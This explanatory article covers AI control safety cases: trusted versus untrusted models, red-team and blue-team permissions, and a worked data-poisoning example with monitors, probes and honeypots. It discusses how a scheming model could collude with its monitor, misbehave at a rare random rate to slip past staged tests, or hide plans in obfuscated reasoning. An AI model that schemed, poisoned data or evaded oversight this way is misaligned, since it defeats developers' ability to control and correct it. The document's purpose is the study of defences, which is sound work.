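# Safety cases for AI control: deciding which models to trust and what the red and blue teams may know and do

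## What a control safety case claims and what a control evaluation tests

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a developer assumes that a model may be working against the people who built it, and adds safeguards strong enough to prevent a catastrophe anyway. These control measures include monitoring, human review, restrictions on what the model can access, and shutdown. A control safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the measures would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were hostile. Most of the evidence comes from a control evaluation, in which a red team plays the hostile model and a blue team runs the safeguards.

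### Safety cases

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once demonstrated safety mainly by following product design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that practice, because companies could follow the rules without examining their own systems as a whole. The safety case emerged as the alternative and has since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

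A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which has to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its technical safety strategy, quotes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cites the same definition.

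A safety case therefore proves nothing outside its scope. Besides scope, the components that Buhl and colleagues list are the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. In their sketch for a model open to anyone with a free account, the objective is to keep the annual probability of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The case expires once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, and the developer must then write a new one. An internal or outside reviewer examines the case before it goes to whoever decides on deployment, though a regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

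Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because sound ones are hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners think it does. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss a related concern from the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. A developer's argument can omit an entire type of failure, and a reviewer who reads only that argument may never notice. They recommend that regulators also read a "risk case" written by outside experts who look for failures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases in particular for departing from many of the methods that make safety cases useful in older industries.

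### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI developer can make into four kinds, and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, which corresponds to an AI system that could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond if he were not in jail. A trustworthiness argument relies on the robber's behavior, since he could take the diamond but does not. Deference means accepting the word of the security company's chief executive that the diamond is safe. The chief executive corresponds to an AI adviser at least as credible as the human experts it replaces.

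They expect developers to work through the four in that order as systems grow more powerful. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues still considered an inability case appropriate for existing models, but warned that this might not last.

A control argument is close to an inability argument, except that the safeguards count as part of the setting. It therefore holds only if the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

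A control argument also requires the developer to decide which models and users to trust. According to Clymer and colleagues, the developer assumes that some of them will follow their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe and that the rest are reliable. In their example, one model does the work and a "watchdog" model checks it. The developer treats the worker as hostile and the watchdog as reliable. A control case that relies on a second model in this way also needs a trustworthiness argument for that model, which the safeguards do nothing to support.

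### Scheming and the three factors

AI control is a response to the worry that AI systems may scheme. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as a discrepancy between an AI system's objectives and those its developers intended. Misalignment alone need not be very dangerous, since people can correct a system that openly pursues the wrong goal. A scheming system is harder to correct because it pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically. It cooperates while anyone is watching, and acts on its real goals when detection seems unlikely or the gain seems worth the risk. Earlier writers had mostly used "scheming" for a strategy that a model adopts during training, but the paper extends the term to scheming that first appears while the model is in use.

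They then split the risk into a product of three probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that", and "harm" stands for whatever unacceptable outcome the safety case covers, such as a model secretly corrupting the training data of its successor. The formula mainly organises the reasoning. Balesni and colleagues do not require a safety case to end in a number, and they think numbers from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

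Each kind of argument is meant to lower a different part of the product. Inability appears twice in the table because a model may be unable to scheme, or able to scheme but too weak to do much damage. Balesni and colleagues call trustworthiness, Clymer and colleagues' term, "alignment", and they leave out deference. Deference has no factor of its own because an adviser could vouch for any of the three.

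| Argument | Probability it tries to lower | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to scheme | That the model can scheme | The model fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires |
| Inability to do harm | That scheming leads to harm | The model fails tests of sabotage, hacking and similar skills, with no safeguards in place |
| Control | That scheming leads to harm | The red team fails to defeat the safeguards |
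| Trustworthiness | That a model able to scheme will do so | The model passes up staged opportunities to misbehave, or its training lacks features that experiments have linked to scheming |
| Deference | Any of the three | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe |

A developer who relies on control alone assumes that the model can scheme and will, which sets the first two probabilities to one. The total risk then equals P(harm | will scheme), which a control evaluation tries to measure. If that probability were 1%, good evidence that only one in ten models capable of scheming would ever do so would cut the total risk to 0.1%. But Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment too young for a safety case to depend on such evidence, and allow it only a supporting role.

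This pessimistic assumption is useful because it replaces a question about a model's motives with one about its abilities. A scheming model has every reason to behave well when examined, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. But people can test whether a model could get past a given set of safeguards by trying as hard as they can to make it succeed.

### The evaluation

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from the group that proposed control evaluations, compares AI control to corporate security. A careful company assumes that some employee is compromised and makes sure that this person could not do serious damage, rather than trying to prove that every employee is loyal.

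The developer first decides which models might be scheming and classes them as untrusted. The red team takes control of all the untrusted models, looks for strategies that a schemer might follow, and prompts or retrains the models to carry them out. The blue team designs and runs the safeguards. Everything else stays as close as possible to the planned deployment, including the use of the actual models. The result is an estimate of how often an attack would end in an unacceptable outcome. Redwood Research counts catching a model in the act as a win for the blue team, because it reasons that the developer would then be far more likely to shut the model down until a credible fix exists.

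A dangerous-capability test asks whether a model can do some harmful thing at all. It is the special case of a control evaluation in which the blue team has no safeguards.

Balesni and colleagues add a judge. The red team lists the safety properties it thinks a model could violate, and proposes a test and an attack for the most important one. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge decides whether the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the test is a good way to detect it, and whether the attack is fair. If the test shows that the safeguards are insufficient, the blue team has to change them and a new round begins. The contest ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept, though a new attack can reopen it after deployment. The proposal had undergone little practical testing as of 2024, and Balesni and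 colleagues illustrate it with an invented deployment with three rounds.

How reliable the final number is depends on whether the red team attacks at least as well as a real schemer would and has brought out the models' full abilities. Redwood Research roughly estimates that if an evaluation gives less than a 1% chance of catastrophe from scheming models, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may have failed.

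### Trust and affordances

Whether a model is "trusted" or "untrusted" depends on the developer's evidence about it. Buck Shlegeris, who drew the distinction in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023), calls a model trusted when "we are sure that it isn't egregiously unaligned" and so is not treating its developers as adversaries. A model with good intentions is still untrusted if it is capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming. Developers usually trust a model because it is weak, meaning that it fails tests of the ability to scheme.

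In *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats*, Joshua Clymer defines a trusted model as one that behaves in the evaluation as it would in deployment, in every way that bears on safety. The red team builds a hostile substitute for an untrusted model but leaves a trusted one as it is, because the trusted model has no worse behaviour to simulate.

Affordances are the information, access, tools, attempts and resources that a team or a model has to work with. A red team that may read the blue team's plans and try again after each failure has more affordances than one that gets a single attempt without seeing those plans.

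Shah and colleagues write that a reliable control safety case needs a well-designed control evaluation, such as one that justifies which models count as trusted or untrusted and which affordances the red and blue teams receive. They credit this point to a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. AISI had asked for less in 2024, when it noted that a control safety case involves many choices, including the limits on the red team, and urged future work to specify them. Specifying a limit lets critics dispute it, but justifying it also gives them a reason to believe that the test still resembles the danger.

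Both decisions can spoil a result without leaving any trace in it. Trust is the plainer case. The red team never plays a model that the developer has labelled trusted, so the contest contains no round in which that model turns on its developers. If a trusted monitor would in fact wave a harmful action through, the evaluation cannot reveal it, however skilled the red team and however many rounds it plays. Clymer notes that a developer could instead spread probability over the different sets of models that might be untrusted, and average the risk across them:

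P(harm) = Σ P(S) × P(harm | S)

Here S stands for one possible set of scheming models, and the sum runs over all such sets. Calling a monitor trusted gives zero weight to every set that includes it. To take invented figures, suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time when only the working model schemes, and 50% of the time when the monitor schemes with it. A developer who trusts the monitor reports a risk of 1%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the monitor would join in, the risk is actually 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, and no result from the contest as staged would reveal the error. Tests that could estimate that chance are still at the research stage. AISI's Alignment Project lists "trustedness evaluations", meant to assess how likely a model is to scheme, among the work it wants done.

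The affordances given to the red and blue teams can distort the risk estimate. In the hypothetical deployment that Balesni and colleagues describe, the working model can read the company's code and internal messages. A red team without that access might fail where the model would succeed, and its failure would then reflect the test's rules more than the strength of the safeguards. The safeguards can also look stronger than they are if the blue team knows things in the test that it would not know in deployment. Giving the red team too much freedom can make the estimate too high. Clymer points out that earlier control evaluations let the red team train and prompt the untrusted models however it liked, which in effect assumes that each model is scheming, has been trained on data poisoned by an attacker, and has been jailbroken by a user. This keeps the test simple and the estimate cautious,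 but if the estimate is unacceptably high, the developer may need to separate those threats to learn how much of the danger is real.

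## A worked example: how trust assignments set the teams' permissions and the risk estimate

Balesni and colleagues follow one imaginary deployment from the first tests to the final safety case. An AI developer wants an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to build training datasets inside the company. Staff will use the datasets to fine-tune other models for outside partners (fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples), for example to turn a partner's invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues expected leading models to reach this level by early 2026. The agent runs code in an isolated environment and has no unrestricted internet access.

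In the example, the danger is that the agent might deliberately poison a dataset so that models trained on it later serve the agent's goals. Few employees can use the agent, but the stakes are high because it is directly involved in making other AI systems. Balesni and colleagues invented all the figures and do not present the example as realistic or as a showcase of the best techniques. The example is useful because it connects each decision about trust to a number.

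### Why the developer needs a control argument

The developer begins with the two inability arguments. To test whether the agent can scheme, the developer trains the underlying model on a random half of a set of scheming-reasoning tests and scores it on the other half. This training makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. The model does well on most of the tests in which its scheming is visible in its output, and it shows a basic ability to disguise it. Staff will not always be watching, so the developer cannot argue that the agent is unable to scheme.

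The developer also can't argue that a scheming agent would be harmless, because the model does well on many tests of sabotage. When the developer simulates the deployment without safeguards and tells the agent to poison a dataset, the agent succeeds about half the time, so the safeguards have to bring down a risk of about 50%.

The developer also uses the scheming tests to decide how to treat the agent. Because the agent passed them, the developer classes it as untrusted, and the red team may prompt and fine-tune it to carry out any strategy.

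### The three rounds

In round one, the blue team proposes a monitor built on a less capable model. The developer trusts this model because it fails the tests of scheming reasoning that the agent passed. The monitor scores each of the agent's outputs for suspiciousness, and human reviewers check the most suspicious 0.5% before anyone uses the data. If a reviewer finds sabotage, the company shuts the deployment down, discards the new datasets and investigates the ones already in use. The red team controls the agent but not the monitor, and it still wins because the weak monitor often misses subtle sabotage by a more advanced model. A fully trustworthy monitor of the same ability would have missed the same sabotage, so misplaced trust did not cause the failure.

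For round two the blue team switches to a stronger monitor, which runs on the same model as the agent and may reason in writing before it answers. It is much better at recognising sabotage, but it also passes the tests of scheming reasoning. The developer trusted the weaker monitor because it failed those tests, so it now has to assume that the new monitor would help the agent, and the red team gains control of both. The blue team adds several precautions against collusion. It also tests the monitor with honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave that look real) to check that it is honestly trying to flag harm. The red team still gets poisoned data through in what Balesni and colleagues call a significant fraction of cases, though they give no figure.

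The upgrade gave the blue team a better detector, but it also gave the red team a second model to attack with. The basic difficulty with trusting a monitor because tests show it is weak is that a monitor weak enough to trust may be too weak to detect attacks reliably.

In round three, the blue team keeps the untrusted monitor and adds probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally. These probes are applied to the agent and have been trained on examples to tell safe actions from malicious ones. The safeguards combine the probes' scores with the monitor's. The agent and the monitor both remain untrusted, so the argument now relies on the probes.

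Because a probe has no goals and cannot scheme, trusting one means believing that it will still work on a model that is scheming. The developer supports this belief with two sets of tests outside the contest. The first shows that the probes keep working across different languages, subjects and kinds of task, and on text from different models. The second shows that the agent cannot learn to evade probes it has not seen. The red team may retrain its attackers as before, but may not train them against the probes. Balesni and colleagues reason that giving the red team full control over the agent's internals would make the contest too pessimistic, since the blue team could never win and the judge would reject safeguards that work. They acknowledge in a footnote that nobody had yet validated probes in the way their example describes.

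Because of this restriction on the red team, the contest measures only how well the probes perform against an agent that has not been trained to evade them. The evidence that a real schemer could not evade them comes entirely from the separate tests.

This time the red team does much worse, and the judge accepts the remaining risk from this threat, about 0.75%. Balesni and colleagues record no ruling by the judge in the earlier rounds, where the blue team revises its safeguards after each defeat. They also do not explain why 0.75% is low enough. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a deployment ends in catastrophe. The 0.75% assumes that the agent attacks, so to get below 0.1% overall, the developer would need to show that the agent has less than about a 13% chance of attacking.

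### Where the 0.75% comes from

The automated monitoring, which combines the monitor and the probes, misses 1% of the red team's attacks. It flags the other 99% for human reviewers, who fail to recognise 0.5% of them. The share of attacks that nobody notices is therefore

1% + (99% × 0.5%) = 1.495%

About half of the attacks that get through still fail because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves

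1.495% × 50% ≈ 0.75%

The safeguards cut the risk from an attack from 50% to roughly 0.75%. The automated monitoring misses about two thirds of the undetected attacks, and the reviewers miss the rest. The red team doesn't control the reviewers in any round, so the estimate also assumes that the reviewers are loyal.

Halving the figure at the end assumes that undetected attacks fail as often as attacks in general. They may fail less often if the most skilful attacks tend to be the ones that escape detection. If no undetected attack failed, the risk would be 1.495%.

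There is also the matter of time. The 0.75% comes from counting single attacks, while the safety case covers a year, during which the agent could try more than once. Clymer and colleagues give a formula for a developer who shuts everything down the first time it catches an attack. An attack that fails unnoticed changes nothing, so the agent can try again, and the sequence ends only when an attempt either succeeds or gets caught. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that success comes first is

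P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Balesni and colleagues do not use this formula, but their figures give 0.7475 / (98.505 + 0.7475), which is still about 0.75%. Extra attempts add almost no risk because nearly every attempt ends the deployment. If the company instead blocked the attacks it caught and continued the deployment, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 53%.

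Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts are not really independent, because a system that fails without being noticed may learn something about the safeguards. To account for this, they suggest giving the AI a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

### The claims beneath the figure

The result of the contest is only one part of the safety case, which argues that the deployment poses no unacceptable risk during its one-year lifetime. The developer has to divide that risk into separate threats and address each one, although the example covers only data poisoning. For that threat, Balesni and colleagues set out a tree of claims in which each claim rests on the ones below it. The control branch ends in seven claims, and the table shows which of them the developer could support by running more test attacks.

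| Claim at the bottom of the tree | Can more test attacks support it? |
|---|---|
| The red team's attacks succeed at most 0.75% of the time | Yes |
| The red team's strategies are as capable as a real misaligned agent's | No |
| The red team missed no significantly better strategy | No |
| The agent's abilities will not grow significantly during deployment | Only if the developer keeps testing during deployment |
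| The monitors will work as well on a real misaligned agent | No |
| The safeguards will stay consistent and effective | Only if the developer keeps testing during deployment |
| If it catches the agent, the company will shut it down at once and investigate its datasets | Yes, if the test includes these steps |

Suppose the red team fails in 990 attacks out of 1,000. Either strong safeguards or a mediocre red team could produce that result. Another thousand attacks by the same people would not show which is the cause, because the test includes no real misaligned agent to compare them with. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team is more capable than such an agent. The results also don't cover attack strategies that nobody thought of.

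The claim about the monitors has a different weakness because its evidence comes from imitations of scheming. The blue team prompts models for the probes' malicious examples and writes some by hand, and the red team instructs or trains a model to act as the attacker. A model that schemed for its own reasons might behave the same way while computing something different internally. More imitations would only show more precisely how the probes handle imitations. A direct test of the probes would need examples of models genuinely scheming, which Balesni and colleagues note are hard to obtain.

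Their outline omits the evidence a real safety case would need for these claims, and they say that finding it is often an open research problem.

Even the claim that test results can support requires many test attacks. Balesni and colleagues report a success rate of "approximately" 0.75%, which becomes "at most" 0.75% in the claim tree. A measured rate could easily be somewhat lower than the true one by chance, so a developer can justify "at most" only by testing enough attacks to leave a margin. Balesni and colleagues do not report how many attacks the red team made. If the monitoring missed 1% of attacks, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent attacks would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 299. The red team therefore needs about 300 attacks without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%, and about 600 to show the same for the reviewers'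 0.5%.

In the example, though, the monitoring misses some attacks. Three misses in 300 would give exactly the 1% miss rate that Balesni and colleagues assume, but at the same level of confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. Using 2.6% in the calculation doubles the final risk to about 1.5%. These figures account only for sampling error and assume that the attacks are independent. If the 300 attacks were small variations on five ideas, they would provide much less information than 300 independent attacks.

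### If the trust was misplaced

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a general problem with estimates like this one, using the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth as their test case. A risk calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual probability, one also has to allow for the argument being wrong:

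P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. In the paper's illustration, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion according to a report. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader should put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the estimate.

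Balesni and colleagues do not make this adjustment to their own example, but it works like the earlier average over sets of scheming models. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer was wrong to trust the probes, and that in that case the safeguards fail entirely and the risk returns to 50%. Then

0.95 × 0.75% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.2%

This is more than four times the figure the judge accepted. Like the other numbers, the 5% is invented, so it is worth checking how much the answer depends on it.

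| Chance that the trust was misplaced | Overall risk from an attack | Share of the risk due to misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75% | None |
| 1% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 88% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 94% |

Once the chance of misplaced trust passes about 1.5%, it contributes more to the risk than all the attacks the red team measured, which affects where the developer should spend its effort. In the 5% case, halving the measured success rate would lower the overall risk only from 3.2% to 2.9%. Halving the chance that trust in the probes is misplaced would lower it to 2.0%.

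A doubt of one or two percent would be modest. Ord and colleagues cite research on biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The probes in the example depend on a technique that nobody had yet validated for this purpose, so a developer would need strong reasons to be more certain of it than of an ordinary published paper.

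The assumption that the safeguards fail entirely is probably too pessimistic. Even if the probes were useless, the untrusted monitor and the human reviewers would still be in place, much as in round two. The red team often got past that arrangement, but Balesni and colleagues do not give a rate. If the risk with useless probes were 10% instead of 50%, a 5% chance of misplaced trust would give an overall risk of about 1.2%.

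The 0.75% estimate could also be too high, if the red team was more capable than the real agent. Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. They answer that when an estimate is already very low, nearly any correction has to be upwards. This applies here too, though less strongly, because the true risk can be at most 0.75 percentage points below the estimate but almost 50 points above it.

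### Combining probabilities across the claims

The calculation above puts all the doubt into a single number. A developer could instead estimate how likely each claim in the tree is to be true and work upwards from there. Clymer and colleagues describe this as an optional last step, and mention that engineers have evaluated safety cases for some NASA spacecraft in this way. The technical name for the result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims with probabilities that depend on one another. Two rules do most of the work. When a conclusion needs both of two claims,

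P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

When either claim would be enough,

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The control branch of the data-poisoning case needs all seven of its claims, so the first rule applies and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to part of a safety case about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. That part argued that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It also involved seven probabilities: three for pieces of evidence and four for the soundness of the reasoning that connected them. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each. They thought this would be very hard, above all for judgments about the future, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still.

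The control branch has the same structure, so the same arithmetic applies. If the developer were 95% sure of each of the seven claims, and the claims were independent, it would be only about 70% sure that all of them held. If it were 90% sure of each, it would be 48% sure of all seven.

Barrett and colleagues call this multiplication the product method. They also use a more cautious method, the sum of doubts, which adds up the chance that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 100%. For seven claims at 95% each, it gives 65% instead of 70%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts does not need it, because the chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false, however the claims are related. This makes it the safer method when nobody knows how the claims depend on one another.

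In the data-poisoning case, the claims clearly depend on one another, because a red team as capable as a real misaligned agent is less likely to have missed a significantly better strategy. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that the red team is that capable and 80% sure that it hasn't missed such a strategy. Treating the two claims as independent gives a 64% chance that both are true, but if the second is 95% likely when the first is true, the chance is 76%. This is why the first rule uses P(A | B) instead of P(A). Here the dependence raises the combined probability, because the doubts about the two claims overlap and multiplying 80% by 80% counts some of them twice.

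When a developer offers two arguments for the same conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound is lower if they tend to fail together than if they are independent. Balesni and colleagues back up the control argument with what they present as a separate argument, based on a test in which the agent faces 1,000 honeypots and behaves safely in 99.9% of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the control argument is 90% likely to be sound and the honeypot argument 50%. If the two are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one is sound.

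But the developer also uses probes to check that the agent was not just pretending to behave well in the honeypots. These probes look for something different from those in the control test, but both kinds depend on the assumption that probes work on real schemers. If the control argument failed because that assumption was false, the honeypot argument would probably fail too. Lowering the honeypot argument's chance of being sound when the control argument fails from 50% to 10% reduces the combined figure to 91%, barely more than the control argument provides alone. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend adding further arguments, provided they are independent of the first. Within the control test, the blue team makes the probes and the monitor more independent by training them on different data, so that they are less likely to fail together.

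The agent misbehaved in 0.1% of the honeypots, but this rate does not measure the probability that it is a schemer, because a cautious schemer could behave well in every staged situation. Multiplying the 0.1% by the 0.75% from the control test to get a risk below one in 100,000 would therefore also be a mistake, and Balesni and colleagues do not do this.

A combined probability of 70% for the whole tree is the developer's confidence in the safety case's argument, and does not imply a 30% chance of disaster. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose past predictions of sunshine came true 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, and is separate from what any forecast predicts, even when the forecast is itself a probability. In the same way, the 70% is separate from the 0.75%, which is part of what the safety case claims. Combining the two into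 one risk estimate also requires a guess at how likely an attack would be to succeed if the argument were wrong.

AI developers lack the forecaster's records, which is the easiest way to understand why Balesni and colleagues expect such numbers to be miscalibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster's 1% events happen about 1% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record of which control safety cases for scheming models held and which failed. Balesni and colleagues give their warning in passing, but other parts of their paper suggest why the inputs would be unreliable too. They say that there is no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions, that methods for bringing out a model's full abilities are at an early stage, and that there is no agreed way to check that a developer has thought of every threat.

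Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less subjective by having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat that process and inspect the reasoning more easily than with human experts, but the estimates can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They recommend that developers prioritize doubts by how much each would reduce confidence in the conclusion, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. In the data-poisoning example, the doubt about whether probes work on real schemers would rank near the top, because both the control argument and the honeypot argument depend on the answer.

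## Trusting a model because it is too weak to scheme

Shlegeris concluded in a 2023 essay that the only reasonable conservative way for developers to decide which models might be deceiving them was to measure the models' capabilities. A model too weak to work out how to deceive its developers is not plotting against them, whatever goals it learned in training. The essay is about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training so that it can act on other goals later, but the same reasoning applies to scheming more broadly.

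The test Shlegeris proposed is a multiple-choice quiz. Some questions cover strategy, such as how a misaligned AI should carry out a "treacherous turn", the moment when it stops cooperating and acts against its developers. Others cover situational awareness, which is what a model knows about its own circumstances, such as what share of the code it writes is read by a human before it runs. The developer fine-tunes the model on part of the quiz and scores it on the rest. Shlegeris suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do fairly badly, based on conversations with it.

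A model that fails most capability tests today might pass them next month with better tools or instructions. Shlegeris thought this mattered much less for tests of whether a model can scheme, because a model that wrote down its plans would reveal them. It would have to work out its strategy within a forward pass, a single run of the network's calculations that produces one word or part of a word, and better tools do not help with that. So if even fine-tuning cannot make a model answer correctly, the model is probably safe. Shlegeris also expected fine-tuning to make it very hard for a model to fake a low score, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

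As a result, the more useful a model is, the less a developer can trust it. The developer has clever untrusted models, weak trusted models that are extremely cheap to run, and a little expensive human attention. Shlegeris guessed that by the time AI made the leading labs ten times faster, the untrusted models would be about as intelligent as people and the trusted ones somewhat less intelligent.

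Shlegeris thought it less than 50% likely that deceptive alignment would be a notable problem before AI made human workers obsolete, so classing a model as untrusted is a precaution. A developer who wrongly distrusts a model has to do extra review or use a worse monitor. That is a smaller loss than wrongly trusting a model, because the developer doesn't see that mistake.

### Visible, obfuscated and hidden reasoning

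The quiz tests an ability that Balesni and colleagues call scheming reasoning, which is the thinking a model needs in order to scheme. It depends on situational awareness, since a model cannot hide from overseers it knows nothing about. Balesni and colleagues divide scheming reasoning into three forms according to how much of it an overseer could see.

| Form of scheming reasoning | Where it happens | What follows if a model is capable of it |
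|---|---|---|
| Visible | In the model's written text, in plain words | The developer can rely on the model only while something trustworthy reads what it writes |
| Obfuscated | In the written text, but disguised | Reading the text is no longer enough, because an innocent-looking passage may carry a plan |
| Hidden | In the model's internal calculations, with nothing written down | No check on the text can help, so the developer has to treat the model as untrusted or find a way to examine its internals |

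A model that fails tests of all three forms can be trusted most, since it could not scheme even if unmonitored. A model capable only of the visible form could serve as a monitor if something else read its reasoning, but the safety case would then also depend on that reader. Balesni and colleagues think the most worrying schemers would combine significant hidden reasoning with goals that persist across conversations. In 2024 they judged that leading systems were "on the verge" of being able to reason in this way, and only in a form that people could easily oversee if they made the effort.

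A commenter on Shlegeris's essay pointed out a gap in the quiz, which concentrates on hidden reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, could teach it to spread a plan over many forward passes by leaving itself notes that humans cannot interpret. The commenter accepted the argument for GPT-4 but was unsure how confident anyone could be about frontier models twelve months later. Shlegeris agreed that the argument fails if a model has a secret scratchpad, and that developers would then face the usual problem that better tools or more room to write might unlock an ability the test missed. A low score on hidden reasoning therefore supports trust only if the developer can also show that the model's written reasoning means what it appears to mean.

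### From a set of tests to a verdict

No single test measures whether a model can scheme. Balesni and colleagues propose a four-step capability evaluation. The developer first draws a capability graph, a diagram that breaks scheming down into the simpler abilities it requires. To deceive an evaluator, for example, a model might need to recognise that it is being evaluated, work out what the evaluator hopes to see, and keep its answers consistent with that. The developer then designs tasks for each ability, runs the model on them in a way that draws out its full abilities, and combines the scores into an overall judgment of its ability to scheme.

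Aggregation is where the structure of the graph matters most. If scheming requires every one of several abilities, then lacking one of them is enough to rule it out, and the chance that a model has them all cannot be higher than its chance of having the one it is worst at:

P(A and B and C) ≤ min[P(A), P(B), P(C)]

A cautious developer reports the lowest of a model's scores on the skills scheming requires, not their product, because the model may show all of those skills in the same runs. Suppose a hypothetical model recognises evaluations in 60% of runs, plans well in 40% and conceals its plan in 5%. Multiplying these figures gives 1.2%, but if the model also recognises the evaluation and plans well in every run where it conceals its plan, it does all three in 5% of runs.

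The argument is harder to make when a model could get past its overseers in more than one way, such as by careful planning or by some cruder method. The developer then has to show that the model would fail at both, and has to add together the model's chances of success by each method instead of taking the smallest.

Clymer and colleagues make a related argument from precursor capabilities, which are simpler abilities that a model must have before it could fake good behaviour. If tests show that a model lacks one of them, it can't be faking. These abilities are easier to test than scheming itself, and a model would normally acquire them earlier, so it would lose its trusted status some time before it became dangerous. The weak point is the need to show that no model could scheme without the precursor, since people may be tempted to assume that an AI would need to scheme the way a person would.

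Balesni and colleagues' procedure assumes that the evaluation is complete, covering every ability and route that matters, and relevant, meaning that success or failure on the tasks reflects what the model could do in deployment. A quiz on treacherous turns, for instance, might mostly measure familiarity with the AI safety literature. That error does little damage if it makes a harmless model look capable, but it is dangerous if a model that fails an abstract question about deception can still deceive in a setting that gives it more information.

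In another exchange under Shlegeris's essay, a commenter pointed out that a model could misbehave on a small random share of occasions. It would need a rough idea of how often people check its work, but it would not have to tell a test from the real thing. A model that misbehaved one time in a thousand would have about a 61% chance of getting through 500 staged opportunities without a slip (0.999 to the power 500), and would then misbehave about 100 times in 100,000 real ones. According to the commenter, GPT-4 could almost come up with this strategy without writing out its reasoning. So a graph that treats recognising tests as essential would be incomplete, because it would leave out a route that a fairly weak model might find.

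The reply was that a model unable to answer the quiz would be quite unlikely to come up with the overall plan, even if it had all the knowledge the plan required. That seems right for a model that has to invent the idea. It is less convincing as an answer to another commenter, who noted that models learn from human writing, which is full of people pretending to be more loyal than they are. A model might copy this behaviour without working out why it is useful. The reply also included an estimate that GPT-4 already seemed close to the conservative threshold for distrust, which would put the limit for a trusted model at roughly the level of the best model of 2023.

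Besides setting a pass mark, evaluators could use the scores to limit the red team. Some attacks would require models to coordinate without communicating openly, and Shlegeris suggested measuring how well they do this in coordination games. The red team could then use only as much coordination as the models had shown. The models would still be treated as untrusted, but the red team would no longer rely on abilities the models lack. If the evaluation underestimated the models' ability to coordinate, though, the red team would attack less well than the models could.

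### Stealth and situational awareness in recent models

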